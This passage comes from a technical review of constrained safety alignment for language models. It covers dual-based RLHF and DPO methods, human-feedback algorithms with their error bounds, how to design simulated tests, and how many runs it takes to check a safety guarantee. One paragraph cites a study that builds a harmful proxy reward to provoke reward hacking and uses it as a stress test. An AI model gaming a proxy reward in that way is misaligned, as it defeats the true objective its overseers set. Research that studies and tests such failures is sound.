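*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the fact that the dual function depends only on the reference policy and the rewards. Its algorithm samples responses from the reference policy once, finds the multiplier from those samples, and then trains the policy once. Du and colleagues report that the algorithm's guarantee assumes the true optimum $\pi^*$ also meets the constraint under the fitted cost model, which is hard to verify. Lowering the threshold by $\varepsilon_2$, as in the previous section, would make this assumption hold with high probability.

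Li and colleagues object instead that a neural network may be unable to reach the exact Gibbs policy that the one-shot calculation assumes. The calculation also averages $\exp((r_1+\lambda r_2)/\eta)$ over the samples, so a few rare samples may determine the multiplier when the KL weight $\eta$ is small. With a combined reward range of 1 and $\eta=0.1$, one response can count about 22,000 times as much as another.

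*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, training the policy nearly to completion in each round. Its theory mainly concerns the error from using a neural network instead of an arbitrary policy. According to Du and colleagues, the theory assumes that this error is bounded and that the dual function is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. Latham and Moharrami prove that the KL version is strongly convex on any bounded interval if the constraint reward varies between responses. But their lower bound on the curvature contains the factor $e^{-2B(1+R)/\eta}$, which is about $4\times10^{-7}$ for $B=1$, $R=2.66$ and $\eta=0.5$, so the guarantee can be very weak even when the assumption holds.

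### Asking people while training runs

Liu and colleagues present two algorithms that compute the numbers the update needs directly from votes, without fitting a reward model. Their setting has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and the discounted rewards described in the previous section.

In the first algorithm, NPGPD-HF, each round considers every combination of a state and an action. The system generates one trajectory that starts in that state with that action, and another that starts in the same state and follows the current policy from the beginning. $M$ annotators say which trajectory is more helpful, and $M$ say which is more harmless. If $p$ is the share who prefer the trajectory with the chosen action, then

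$$\sigma^{-1}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

estimates the difference in reward between the two. On average, this difference is the action's advantage, the amount by which taking it beats the policy's usual behaviour. The update multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of its combined advantage, so actions that people prefer become more likely.

Comparisons can't show whether the policy meets the threshold, so $M$ more annotators judge whether a trajectory from the current policy is harmless in absolute terms. The solver then uses their judgments to update the multiplier.

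Both error bounds have the same three parts:

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first part comes from stopping after $T$ rounds, the second from asking only $M$ people per question, and the third from cutting trajectories off after $H$ steps. Each part has to be reduced separately, so running the algorithm for longer doesn't make up for a small panel. The third part is rarely the main problem because it shrinks quickly as $H$ grows. With $\gamma=0.9$, it falls from 1.2 at 20 steps to 0.002 at 80 steps.

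The panel size is harder to choose, because inverting a vote share magnifies its noise when the panel is nearly unanimous. If 45 of 64 people prefer one trajectory, the estimated difference is 0.86, and one more vote raises it to 0.94. At 61 votes the estimate is 3.01, and one more vote raises it to 3.43. A unanimous panel would give an infinite estimate, so Liu and colleagues clip the vote share to the largest difference that the rewards allow. That limit is about 10 when $\gamma=0.9$ and trajectories are long, so a unanimous panel of any size counts as a difference of about 10. Du and colleagues' version of primal-dual DPO has no such clip in its safety-label step. For a response with a true cost of 3, even a panel of 64 would be unanimous about 4% of the time.

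The constant $L$ in the bound is the steepest slope of the inverted curve, which is about 22,000 for Bradley–Terry answers and differences of up to 10. At that value, the second part of the bound would drop below 1 only with about 11 billion votes on each question. In simulation, Liu and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 64 votes per question, so this part of the bound is far too loose to set a panel size.

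The second algorithm, ZPGPD-HF, needs fewer human comparisons per round. It shifts all the policy's parameters by a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction, and people compare a trajectory from the shifted policy with one from the current policy. If they prefer the one from the shifted policy, the policy moves in that direction; otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. The policy has $d=|S||A|$ parameters, and testing one random direction gives little information about the others, so the updates are much noisier.

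Its bound on the constraint violation is

$$\frac{d}{T^{1/4}}+d^{3/2}\Big(\frac{\log M}{M}\Big)^{1/4}+d^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}}.$$

The bound on suboptimality shrinks faster with the panel size, as $\sqrt{\log M/M}$. But the appendix's bound on the bias of each gradient estimate shrinks only like $M^{-1/4}$ under the prescribed $\mu$, so it is safer to plan for the slower rate in both.

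For both algorithms, the bounds apply to averages over all $T$ rounds, so they leave the last policy uncovered.

### Exploration bonuses

New feedback can also fix poor coverage. Du and colleagues' online variant does this by adding to the training loss an exploration bonus that is larger for responses the existing comparisons cover poorly.

DPO scores a preferred response by $\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and the online variant subtracts the bonus from this score during training. The policy then has to give the response a higher probability to restore the score that best fits the data. With a KL weight $\eta$ of 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 requires $\pi/\pi_0$ to be $e^5$, or about 148, times as large. The policy therefore produces poorly covered responses more often, people compare them, and the bonus shrinks as the data accumulate.

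This is the opposite of the pessimism recommended for fixed datasets. Pessimism makes sense when nobody can check a doubtful response, but here annotators can check it in the next round. The exploring policy has to produce responses whose safety is uncertain, so annotators should see them before users do.

Du and colleagues believe that theirs is the first bound for this problem that doesn't depend on the original dataset's coverage. It still depends on the number of prompt-response pairs. If each round collects $N_{\text{on}}$ comparisons, the estimation error is roughly proportional to

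$$\frac{|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|}{\sqrt{K\,N_{\text{on}}}},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ count the prompts and responses. The total number of new comparisons therefore has to grow with the square of the number of pairs. With 100 prompts and 10 responses each, that factor is a million. For open-ended text the bound gives no usable number, unless someone extends the analysis to features that let the model learn about one response from another.

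### Counting the answers

The following counts of human answers are calculated from the published error bounds. They ignore logarithms and constants, so they show only how the number of answers grows as the target error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

| Method | Terms in the bound | Human answers | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rewards with a fixed dataset | $N^{-1/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ comparisons | 4 times |
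| NPGPD-HF | $T^{-1/2}$, $M^{-1/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ answers | 16 times |
| Primal-dual DPO, multiplier updates | $K^{-1/2}$, $N^{-1/2}$, $M^{-1/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ safety labels | 64 times |
| ZPGPD-HF, violation bound | $T^{-1/4}$, $M^{-1/4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ answers | 256 times |

For NPGPD-HF, the total number of human answers is the number of rounds times the number of people per question, and each has to grow like $\varepsilon^{-2}$. In ZPGPD-HF, both numbers grow like $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Primal-dual DPO needs $KNM$ safety labels, because each of its $K$ rounds needs $N$ responses with $M$ labels each. These are in addition to the fixed comparisons that it trains on.

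The number of answers also depends on the number of states and actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, NPGPD-HF needs $M$ helpfulness answers and $M$ harmlessness answers for each of the 40 combinations, plus $M$ absolute judgements. That is $81M$ answers per round with one set of trajectories, or 5,184 when $M=64$. A run of 1,000 rounds would take 5.2 million answers. ZPGPD-HF needs only $3M$ per round, or 192, however many states there are. However, its bound requires a total that grows like $d^{10}$, and $40^{10}$ is about $10^{16}$.

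These counts can't be used to rank the methods, because they are upper bounds and the meaning of $\varepsilon$ varies between rows. A method may need far fewer answers than its bound. For fitted rewards, $\varepsilon$ is the error of one final policy that answers with a single response, assuming linear rewards and exact averages. For Liu and colleagues' algorithms, it is an average over a whole run of a system that acts many times, with no KL penalty or assumption of linear rewards. The count in the first row also rises if the developer requires zero violation and the Slater margin is small.

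Part of the difference arises because the algorithms with fresh feedback base each multiplier update only on answers from the current round, while a fitted reward model uses every comparison at every solver step. A developer could keep the old safety labels and fit one calibrated constraint reward to all of them, so that later rounds need fewer new labels. Du and colleagues' experiments use a published cost model, which removes the human labels from the training loop altogether, but the multiplier then depends on that model's errors.

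## Building a simulated test with known true rewards

Suboptimality and constraint violation both depend on the true rewards, which can't be observed in real preference data. In a simulated test, the experimenter chooses the true rewards, draws preference labels from a formula, and runs the method on those labels alone. The experimenter can then use the true rewards to compute both errors of the learned policy exactly. Latham and Moharrami describe such a test in an appendix. It is a good model to follow, but several of its steps can mislead someone who copies them without checking.

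### Drawing the rewards and labels

Latham and Moharrami use 100 prompts with 10 possible responses each, few enough to calculate every average exactly. Each prompt-response pair gets a random feature vector of length 1, and the two reward vectors $\theta_1^*$ and $\theta_2^*$ are also random with length 1. Each comparison consists of a random prompt, two responses drawn from the reference policy, and one randomly drawn Bradley–Terry label per criterion. Each seed has 3,000 comparisons, and the method uses progressively more of them in steps of 300.

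The appendix doesn't give the number of features, which affects how noisy the labels are. The calculations below assume 10 features, perpendicular reward vectors and, unless stated otherwise, a uniform reference policy. Their results are approximate averages over many random problems.

Under these assumptions, the rewards of two different responses typically differ by about 0.45. A simulated annotator picks the truly better response 59% of the time, and two simulated annotators agree on 52% of pairs. The human annotators in *Safe RLHF* agreed on 66.53% of safety rankings. Matching that figure would require reward vectors with nearly four times the norm. Until the experimenter matches the simulated noise to that of real annotators, 3,000 simulated answers can't be treated as equivalent to 3,000 human ones.

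It also helps to calculate the expected error before running anything. The usual large-sample approximation puts the typical error in a single reward at 0.28 with 300 comparisons and 0.09 with 3,000. The guaranteed bound with explicit constants is uninformative until about 10,000 comparisons, so a plot that stops at 3,000 can't test it. The plot can still show whether the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, in which case it should shrink by a factor of about 3.2 between 300 and 3,000 comparisons.

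### Tilting the reference policy

The reference policy favours some mixture of the two rewards:

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta_0}\big\langle w\theta_1^*+(1-w)\theta_2^*,\ \phi(x,a)\big\rangle\Big).$$

A high $w$ tilts it towards responses with a high target reward. A small $\eta_0$ concentrates it on fewer responses, which worsens coverage. By Latham and Moharrami's formula, $w=0.9$ favours the target reward, and their results fit the formula, although they describe the effect of $w$ the other way round in their text.

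Changing $w$ also changes the strength of the tilt, because the mixed vector has an average squared length of $w^2+(1-w)^2$. The vector is about 19% longer at $w=0.9$ than at $w=0.3$. Rescaling it to length 1 removes this side effect.

A strong tilt wastes comparisons too. Under a uniform policy, 10% of pairs contain the same response twice and carry no information. With $\eta_0=0.1$, roughly half do. The appendix doesn't report $\eta_0$, so the number of useful comparisons behind its plots is unknown.

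A larger problem is that the reference policy also appears in the KL penalty, so changing $w$ changes the objective and the best permitted policy as well as the data. To study coverage alone, the experimenter can keep one reference policy in the objective and draw the comparisons from a different policy. Latham and Moharrami's estimation bound still applies in that case.

### Setting the threshold

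Latham and Moharrami set the threshold with the true rewards, using 10,000 samples:

$$J_{\min}=E_0+\text{frac}\cdot(E_{\text{hi}}-E_0).$$

Here $E_0$ is the average constraint reward of the Gibbs policy with a multiplier of 0, and $E_{\text{hi}}$ is the same average with a multiplier of 5. Any frac between 0 and 1 gives a constraint that binds and that some policy can meet. It also keeps the best multiplier between 0 and 5, which rules out the hardest problems in advance. The appendix doesn't report frac, but the following values show how much depends on it, with the paper's KL weight of 0.05:

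| frac | Threshold | Slater margin | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.015 | 4.1 |

The highest average that any policy can reach is about 0.48, so a threshold set halfway leaves a margin of about 0.24. With a multiplier of 0.6, an error in the constraint reward causes a loss smaller than the error itself. A method could do well under these settings and still fail when the margin is small.

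Latham and Moharrami recalibrate the threshold whenever they change $w$, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. With $\eta_0=0.1$ and frac at 0.5, raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.9 would lower the threshold from about 0.30 to 0.24, widen the margin from 0.18 to 0.24, and raise the best multiplier from 0.6 to 0.8. Differences between the curves could come from any of these changes or from coverage. A single threshold would avoid this, because the highest achievable constraint reward doesn't depend on the reference policy.

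### Computing the true optimum

The benchmark for suboptimality is the objective value of the best permitted policy under the true rewards. Latham and Moharrami approximate the best multiplier by running gradient descent with extra iterations, using the true rewards, and treat the corresponding Gibbs policy as the best policy. Any error in this benchmark shifts every suboptimality measured on the same problem by the same amount, so more comparisons won't reveal it.

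The dual function provides a check. If the Gibbs policy for some multiplier $\lambda$ meets the true threshold, then

$$J(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)\ \le\ g(\lambda)=J(\pi_\lambda)+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_2]-J_{\min}\big).$$

The benchmark's error is therefore at most the multiplier times the slack. With a multiplier of 5 and a slack of one millionth, the error is at most five millionths. Bisection on the true rewards reaches that slack in 27 halvings.

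*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) tests a pessimistic version of DPO on synthetic preferences. It likewise computes a high-precision reference solution, which it uses to measure the gap between the value the optimiser reached and the best value of the estimated objective. Reporting this gap alongside the policy's true suboptimality keeps unfinished optimisation from being mistaken for a shortage of data.

### Fitting the rewards and running the solver

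The estimator in Latham and Moharrami's theorem limits the length of the weight vector. Their simulation instead penalizes that length, which keeps the fit stable when there are few comparisons. The penalty pulls every fitted reward towards zero, and how much this matters depends on a detail of the code.

If the experimenter adds $\tfrac{0.01}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the *average* loss per comparison, the fitted rewards are about 19% too small at every sample size. A threshold of 0.30 would then require a true average reward of about 0.37, and a threshold of 0.40 would require 0.49, which no policy can achieve. Adding the same penalty to the *total* loss would make the shrinkage negligible by 300 comparisons.

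This bias makes the policy safer but less useful, so a violation curve can drop to zero because the penalty has shrunk the constraint rewards, even if the estimates are poor. Running the theorem's estimator alongside the penalised one would show the difference.

The solver is projected gradient descent with a step of $\eta/B^2$, where $B$ is the largest fitted constraint reward in absolute value. With $\eta=0.05$ and $B=1$, the smoothness constant is 20. If the cap on the multiplier is 5, the bound on the solver's share of the violation after 1,000 steps is

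$$\frac{20\times5}{1{,}001}\approx0.1.$$

This is about as large as the typical error in a single reward at 3,000 comparisons. The actual shortfall is usually much smaller. With exact rewards, it is below 0.0001 when frac is 0.5 or 0.7. But when frac is 0.99, the multiplier has reached only about 2.7 instead of 4.1, and the policy still falls short by about 0.016.

That shortfall stays the same as the number of comparisons $N$ grows, so on a plot against $N$ it looks like a limit of the data. The experimenter can detect it by recording the estimated constraint violation, which should be near zero when the solver has finished, and by repeating a few runs with ten times as many steps.

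### The results for three values of w

Latham and Moharrami ran the test at three values of $w$ between 0.3 and 0.9 and averaged the results over five seeds. At each value, both errors fell as the number of comparisons grew and ended near zero. The initial constraint violation was higher at larger values of $w$.

The different starting points probably have little to do with learning. With no comparisons, a penalised fit sets every reward to zero, so the Gibbs policy equals the reference policy for any multiplier. The initial violation is the gap between the threshold and the reference policy's average. In the example with $\eta_0=0.1$ and frac at 0.5, that gap is about 0.19 at $w=0.9$, while at $w=0.3$ the reference policy already meets the threshold.

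The plotted quantity also differs from the constraint violation defined earlier. Latham and Moharrami let it go negative when a policy exceeds the threshold, so safe runs can offset unsafe ones in the average. Suppose the policies from five seeds fall short of the threshold by 0.10, 0.06, −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. These signed residuals average zero, but two of the five policies break the constraint, and the average violation is 0.032. The experimenter should set negative values to zero before averaging, and plot the signed residual separately to show how conservative the method is.

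The results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold and the problem is small, but weaker evidence about coverage, since varying $w$ changed several things at once.

### A test with states and actions

Liu and colleagues test their two algorithms on a random decision process with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. They draw the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, rescale them, and require a total harmlessness of at least 0.55. Trajectories last 80 steps, and a panel of $M=16$, 64 or 256 simulated annotators answers each question. They generate the comparisons with Bradley–Terry formulas and the absolute judgements of harmlessness with a logistic formula.

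To score a policy, Liu and colleagues solve a system of linear equations, $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$, where $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy and $r_\pi$ its expected reward in each state. This gives exact values with no sampling noise. The results were:

| Algorithm | Suboptimality | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| NPGPD-HF | Fell quickly, then levelled off. 64 votes beat 16, but 256 added almost nothing. | Fell at a similar rate for all three panel sizes. |
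| ZPGPD-HF | Fell much more slowly. Larger panels helped a lot, and 16 votes ended markedly worse. | 64 and 256 votes ended at similar levels. |

The panel-size term in the NPGPD-HF bound falls by about 40% each time the panel quadruples. Going from 64 to 256 votes barely helped, so some other error probably dominates at those sizes. It could come from stopping too early or from randomness in the trajectories. Cutting trajectories off at 80 steps is an unlikely cause because it changes a total by at most about 0.002. That effect is also too small for the experiment to test the part of the bound that concerns trajectory length.

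The benchmark is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues report computing the optimal reward with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value by taking the best action there. On its own, this method solves the problem without the constraint. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that the equations behind value iteration fail under a constraint, and that the best policy may have to randomise.

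A linear program gives the right answer, as *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) sets out for discounted problems. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program is

$$\max_{q\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,g(s,a)\ge b,$$

$$\sum_a q(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s'.$$

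Here $r$ and $g$ are the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, $b$ is the threshold and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The second line makes the visit counts consistent with the transitions. This test has only 40 unknowns and 11 constraints. Dividing $q(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the optimal policy, and there is always a solution that randomises in at most one state.

Value iteration can be part of a correct calculation if the experimenter applies it to $r+\lambda g$ and searches for the best multiplier $\lambda$, but Liu and colleagues don't mention such a search. If they used the reward alone, their benchmark is too high whenever the reward-maximising policy breaks the constraint. A policy that meets the constraint could then never reach zero suboptimality, and one that gains reward by breaking the constraint would show a positive suboptimality when the correct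 value might be negative.

The size of the mistake depends on the rescaling, which the paper doesn't specify. If totals still ran up to 10, a random policy would already score about 5 on harmlessness, and a threshold of 0.55 would be irrelevant. The falling violation suggests that Liu and colleagues rescaled totals to at most 1, where a random policy scores about 0.5.

On that scale, a rough calculation suggests that the reward-maximising policy would miss the threshold in about 70% of random problems. In those cases the benchmark would typically be around 0.01 too high, compared with an optimum near 0.8. Even if Liu and colleagues made this mistake, it probably had little effect on their main comparison of the algorithms. It would matter more with a stricter threshold or when two methods differ by only about 1%.

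### Stress tests

Both simulations mostly satisfy the assumptions of the theory they accompany. An experimenter can find out how a method fails by violating one assumption at a time and leaving the rest of the problem unchanged.

Raising frac to 0.99 cuts the margin to 0.015, but the multiplier only reaches about 4. The experimenter can make the test harder by making the responses more alike in safety. Shortening the constraint reward vector to a tenth of its length, and lowering the halfway threshold in proportion, gives a margin of 0.025 and raises the best multiplier to about 6. At 3,000 comparisons, the typical error in a fitted constraint reward is still about 0.09, roughly three times the spread of the true constraint rewards.

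Both the calibration formula and the solver's cap need a multiplier above 5 for this test. If the method aims for zero violation, the lower bound from Vaswani and colleagues suggests that halving the margin could quadruple the data needed.

To test the effect of poor coverage, the experimenter can choose pairs that differ little along the constraint reward's direction, while keeping the objective and the threshold fixed. Halving the typical difference in that direction should roughly double the estimation error there. Plotting the errors against both $N$ and the smallest eigenvalue of the comparison covariance shows whether coverage explains them. This test is also well suited to comparing an ordinary method with a pessimistic one.

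**A wrong link function** means that the annotators follow a different curve from the one the method assumes. In a simulation in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the true curve was linear, while most methods assumed a logistic one. Most of these performed significantly worse, and online DPO became unstable or slow. The paper's own method remained robust because it uses only the direction of the majority preference.

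A constraint makes this mismatch more serious. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model evaluation, notes that a wrong link typically multiplies the estimates by an unknown constant but should preserve their order. An unconstrained method can often tolerate this because the best response stays the best, but a constraint's absolute threshold doesn't rescale with the estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) similarly notes that two cost distributions with identical rankings can have different averages, so one can satisfy the constraint while the other violates it.

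For example, suppose annotators prefer the better response with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $z$ is the reward gap and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A logistic fit then makes the rewards about 1.6 times too large, so a true average of only about 0.19 would appear to meet a threshold of 0.30. Adding more comparisons would not remove this violation of 0.11, and the estimated violation would remain zero.

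With random features, generating rewards from 12 features and letting the method see only 10 is too weak a test of how it handles wrong features. The learned policy ignores the two hidden features, so they contribute close to zero to its average constraint reward. The policy loses some target reward but hardly violates the constraint.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) creates a harmful proxy reward in three random decision processes by adding a bonus to the three transitions that a deliberately poor policy visits most. The best policies under the proxy reached only the 12th to 19th percentile of true return. For a constrained test, the experimenter could lower the true constraint reward of the responses that the learned policy picks most often, then draw new labels. The linear fit can capture only part of such a change.

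An even simpler version subtracts 0.1 from every true constraint reward and leaves the threshold alone. Comparisons can't reveal the shift, so a policy that met the threshold exactly before now violates it by 0.1. This problem can't appear in Latham and Moharrami's design, because the true rewards have no offset and the experimenter sets the threshold on the same scale as the rewards.

Using the same random number to draw both labels on a comparison makes them dependent without changing either Bradley–Terry probability. The guarantee still holds when the labels are dependent, so this is a useful control.

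Dependence between different comparisons, which the theorem rules out, is more harmful. Suppose 10 annotators supply all the labels, and each one's constraint reward vector equals the population's plus a random personal vector of length 0.5. Even with unlimited labels from them, averaging over 10 people leaves an error of about 0.05 in each reward. At 3,000 comparisons, sampling error is about 0.09, which masks most of this error. At 30,000, sampling error falls to about 0.03, and beyond that point, recruiting more annotators helps more than collecting more labels from the same 10.

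## Repeating the test and reading the random variation

Two runs of the same simulated test give different errors because each run draws new random numbers. The conclusions we can draw from a set of runs depend on how many there are and which random numbers changed between them.

### What changes between runs

| Source of variation | Covered by the theorem's $1-\delta$? | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
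| Environment (features, true rewards, reference policy, threshold) | No | Redraw it, and average over many datasets in each environment |
| Compared pairs | Yes | Keep the environment, redraw the pairs, and average over many sets of labels |
| Labels | Yes | Keep the pairs and redraw the answers |
| Responses that the solver samples | No | Rerun the solver on the same fitted rewards |
| Initial weights, data order and hardware | No | Retrain on the same comparisons |

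The probability in Latham and Moharrami's theorem is over the pairs and the labels. Two thirds of $\delta$ covers unlucky labels and one third covers unlucky pairs. The environment is fixed, and the same guarantee holds for every environment that meets the theorem's assumptions. The last two sources of variation don't arise in their simulation, because the penalised fit has a single solution and the solver computes exact averages, so the same dataset always gives the same policy, up to numerical precision.

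An interval computed across seeds reflects the variation from whatever differs between them. Latham and Moharrami generate a new dataset for each of their five seeds but set the threshold only once per configuration. This suggests that all five seeds share one environment, though the appendix doesn't say so explicitly. If the true rewards also changed, the same threshold would be harder to meet on some seeds than on others.

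Liu and colleagues don't report the number of runs or any intervals in their experiment section, so a reader can't tell how large a difference between 64 and 256 votes could have been hidden by chance.

An experimenter can separate the two sources of variation by drawing 20 environments and running 20 datasets in each. The average variance within an environment measures the effect of the data. The variance of the 20 environment averages, minus one twentieth of the average within-environment variance, measures the effect of the environment. The total variance is the sum of the two, so standard deviations of 0.03 from the data and 0.04 from the environment give a total standard deviation of 0.05. Running five seeds in a single environment would show only the 0.03 from the data.

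Separating pairs from labels is less useful when the linear model is correct. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then centred close to the true weights for almost any reasonably large set of pairs, and the pairs mainly determine how widely it scatters. Redrawing only the labels therefore reproduces nearly all the variation in the fitted weights. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly studied individual sources of randomness in isolation for neural networks. Fixing the seed may not remove all of these sources, because some GPU computations vary even with the same seed.

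### Language-model seeds usually leave the data fixed

Published seed counts for preference training mostly concern the last row of the table. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports three seeds that change the data order and the initial weights of a small output layer. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, compared with gains of 3.9 to 4.6 points over ordinary DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also used three seeds, which changed the data order, the initial weights and the sampling during reinforcement learning, but not the training examples. Neither experiment measures how much the result would vary with a fresh set of human comparisons, which is the variation the theorem covers.

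Some intervals cover even less of the variation, because they leave out differences between training runs. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a paper on training a type of generative model, reports results for three seeds, but these are three evaluations of the same trained models because repeated training was too expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error usually reported with benchmark results.

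Safety scores can change a lot between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. These runs used ordinary fine-tuning without preferences or a constraint, so the size of the effect may not carry over to constrained RLHF.

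Reward models trained on the same comparisons can also score the same response differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the scores from ten such models had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this variance may come from the offset in the scores, which comparisons don't determine. The offset matters for a constraint reward but not for a target reward.

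Reward models with similar accuracy can still show such disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

### How much five runs can tell

Reinforcement learning researchers have long drawn conclusions from too few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a t-test found a significant difference between the groups ($p=0.0016$). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the example shows that chance can produce such a result but not how often it does. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement-learning papers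 Henderson, Islam and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and it recommends using a power analysis to choose the number of runs.

Later work found that even 10 or 20 runs can be too few. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games and concluded that a reliable median score requires about 50 to 100 runs. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four of the intervals calculated from 10 runs missed the true average. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs, and 30 were enough to estimate the average.

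For roughly normal errors, standard formulas give the following 95% limits. The half-widths are in multiples of the standard deviation across runs.

| Runs | Half-width for the average | Half-width for the next run | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.04 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 2.08 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 0.26 | 2.02 | just under 5% |
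| 299 | 0.11 | 1.97 | just under 1% |

The shaded band on a plot is usually a confidence interval for the average, but a developer who trains one policy and ships it needs the wider interval for the next run. With five runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Another common band, one standard error on each side of the average, contains the true average only 63% of the time with five runs.

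Five runs can be enough to compare two averages if the difference is large relative to the variation between runs. In *SD-Search* (2026), a paper on training search agents, the new method scored 0.428 and a competing method scored 0.404, each with a standard deviation of 0.008 over five seeds. The difference is almost five times its standard error. *SD-Search* still calls five seeds a modest sample and doesn't claim formal significance.

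Constraint violations are harder to summarise because they can't fall below zero. If all five runs meet the threshold, the average violation and its standard deviation are both zero, and a t-interval has no width. The last column of the table is more informative because it shows that five runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

### Testing a promise that holds with 95% probability

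A method that fails on 5% of datasets will get through five runs without a failure 77% of the time. Even a method that fails on 30% of datasets will get through all five about one time in six. To support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, the experimenter needs 59 independent runs without a failure, because $0.95^{59}\approx0.049$. A test that allows one failure needs 93 runs. The experimenter has to choose the number of runs and the allowed failures in advance, since continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

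In a problem with 100 prompts and 10 responses, 59 runs need little computing time. Each solver run of 1,000 steps evaluates about a million exponentials, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second.

With the ordinary threshold, a run should count as a failure only if its violation exceeds $\varepsilon_2$ plus the solver's shortfall, because the theorem allows violations up to that size. Counting every violation as a failure would be a mistake. When the constraint binds and the solver finishes, the estimated average equals the threshold, and the true average is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it. As the dataset grows, the violations therefore shrink, but the share of runs with a violation stays near one half.

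If the experimenter raises the threshold by $\varepsilon_2$, the theorem guarantees no violations, so every violation counts as a failure. But in the earlier 10-feature example, the guaranteed radius at 3,000 comparisons is too large to test either guarantee. A more useful test would raise the threshold by a smaller margin, such as 1.64 estimated standard errors of the policy's average constraint reward, and check whether violations occur in about 5% of runs.

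The test result also depends on whether the environment changes between runs. Suppose a method fails 40% of the time in one environment out of ten and never fails in the others. Its overall failure rate is 4%, so a large enough test that redraws the environment each time would support a rate below 5%. But the theorem guarantees a 95% success rate in *every* environment, and this method falls short of that in a tenth of them. An experimenter can look for difficult environments with a few runs in each, then do 59 fresh runs in the worst one.

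Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated test of this kind on language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a model on some of the prompts and uses the rest to estimate an upper confidence limit on the model's average cost. It returns the model only if that limit meets the threshold. The method should return an unsafe model at most 10% of the time, and it returned none in 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

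The reported failure rate of 0, with a standard deviation of 0, sounds more certain than it is. Thirty trials without a failure put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the promised 10% if the trials are independent. The trials used bootstrap resamples, which approximate fresh datasets only if the pool of prompts is much larger than the 1,000 in each trial.

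The safety criterion also uses a fitted cost model, so the guarantee covers variation in the prompts but not errors in that model. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary.

If a method can decline to return a model, its results also need to include how often it declines. Chittepu and colleagues count a declined model as safe, so a method that always declines would have a perfect safety record. They report that every candidate passed the final check, so their method returned a model in all 30 trials.

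In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with *Safe RLHF* at five thresholds, running one trial at each. *Safe RLHF* failed at the two strictest thresholds, while HC-RLHF did not fail at any. However, one trial without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and the researchers themselves call a single trial insufficient.

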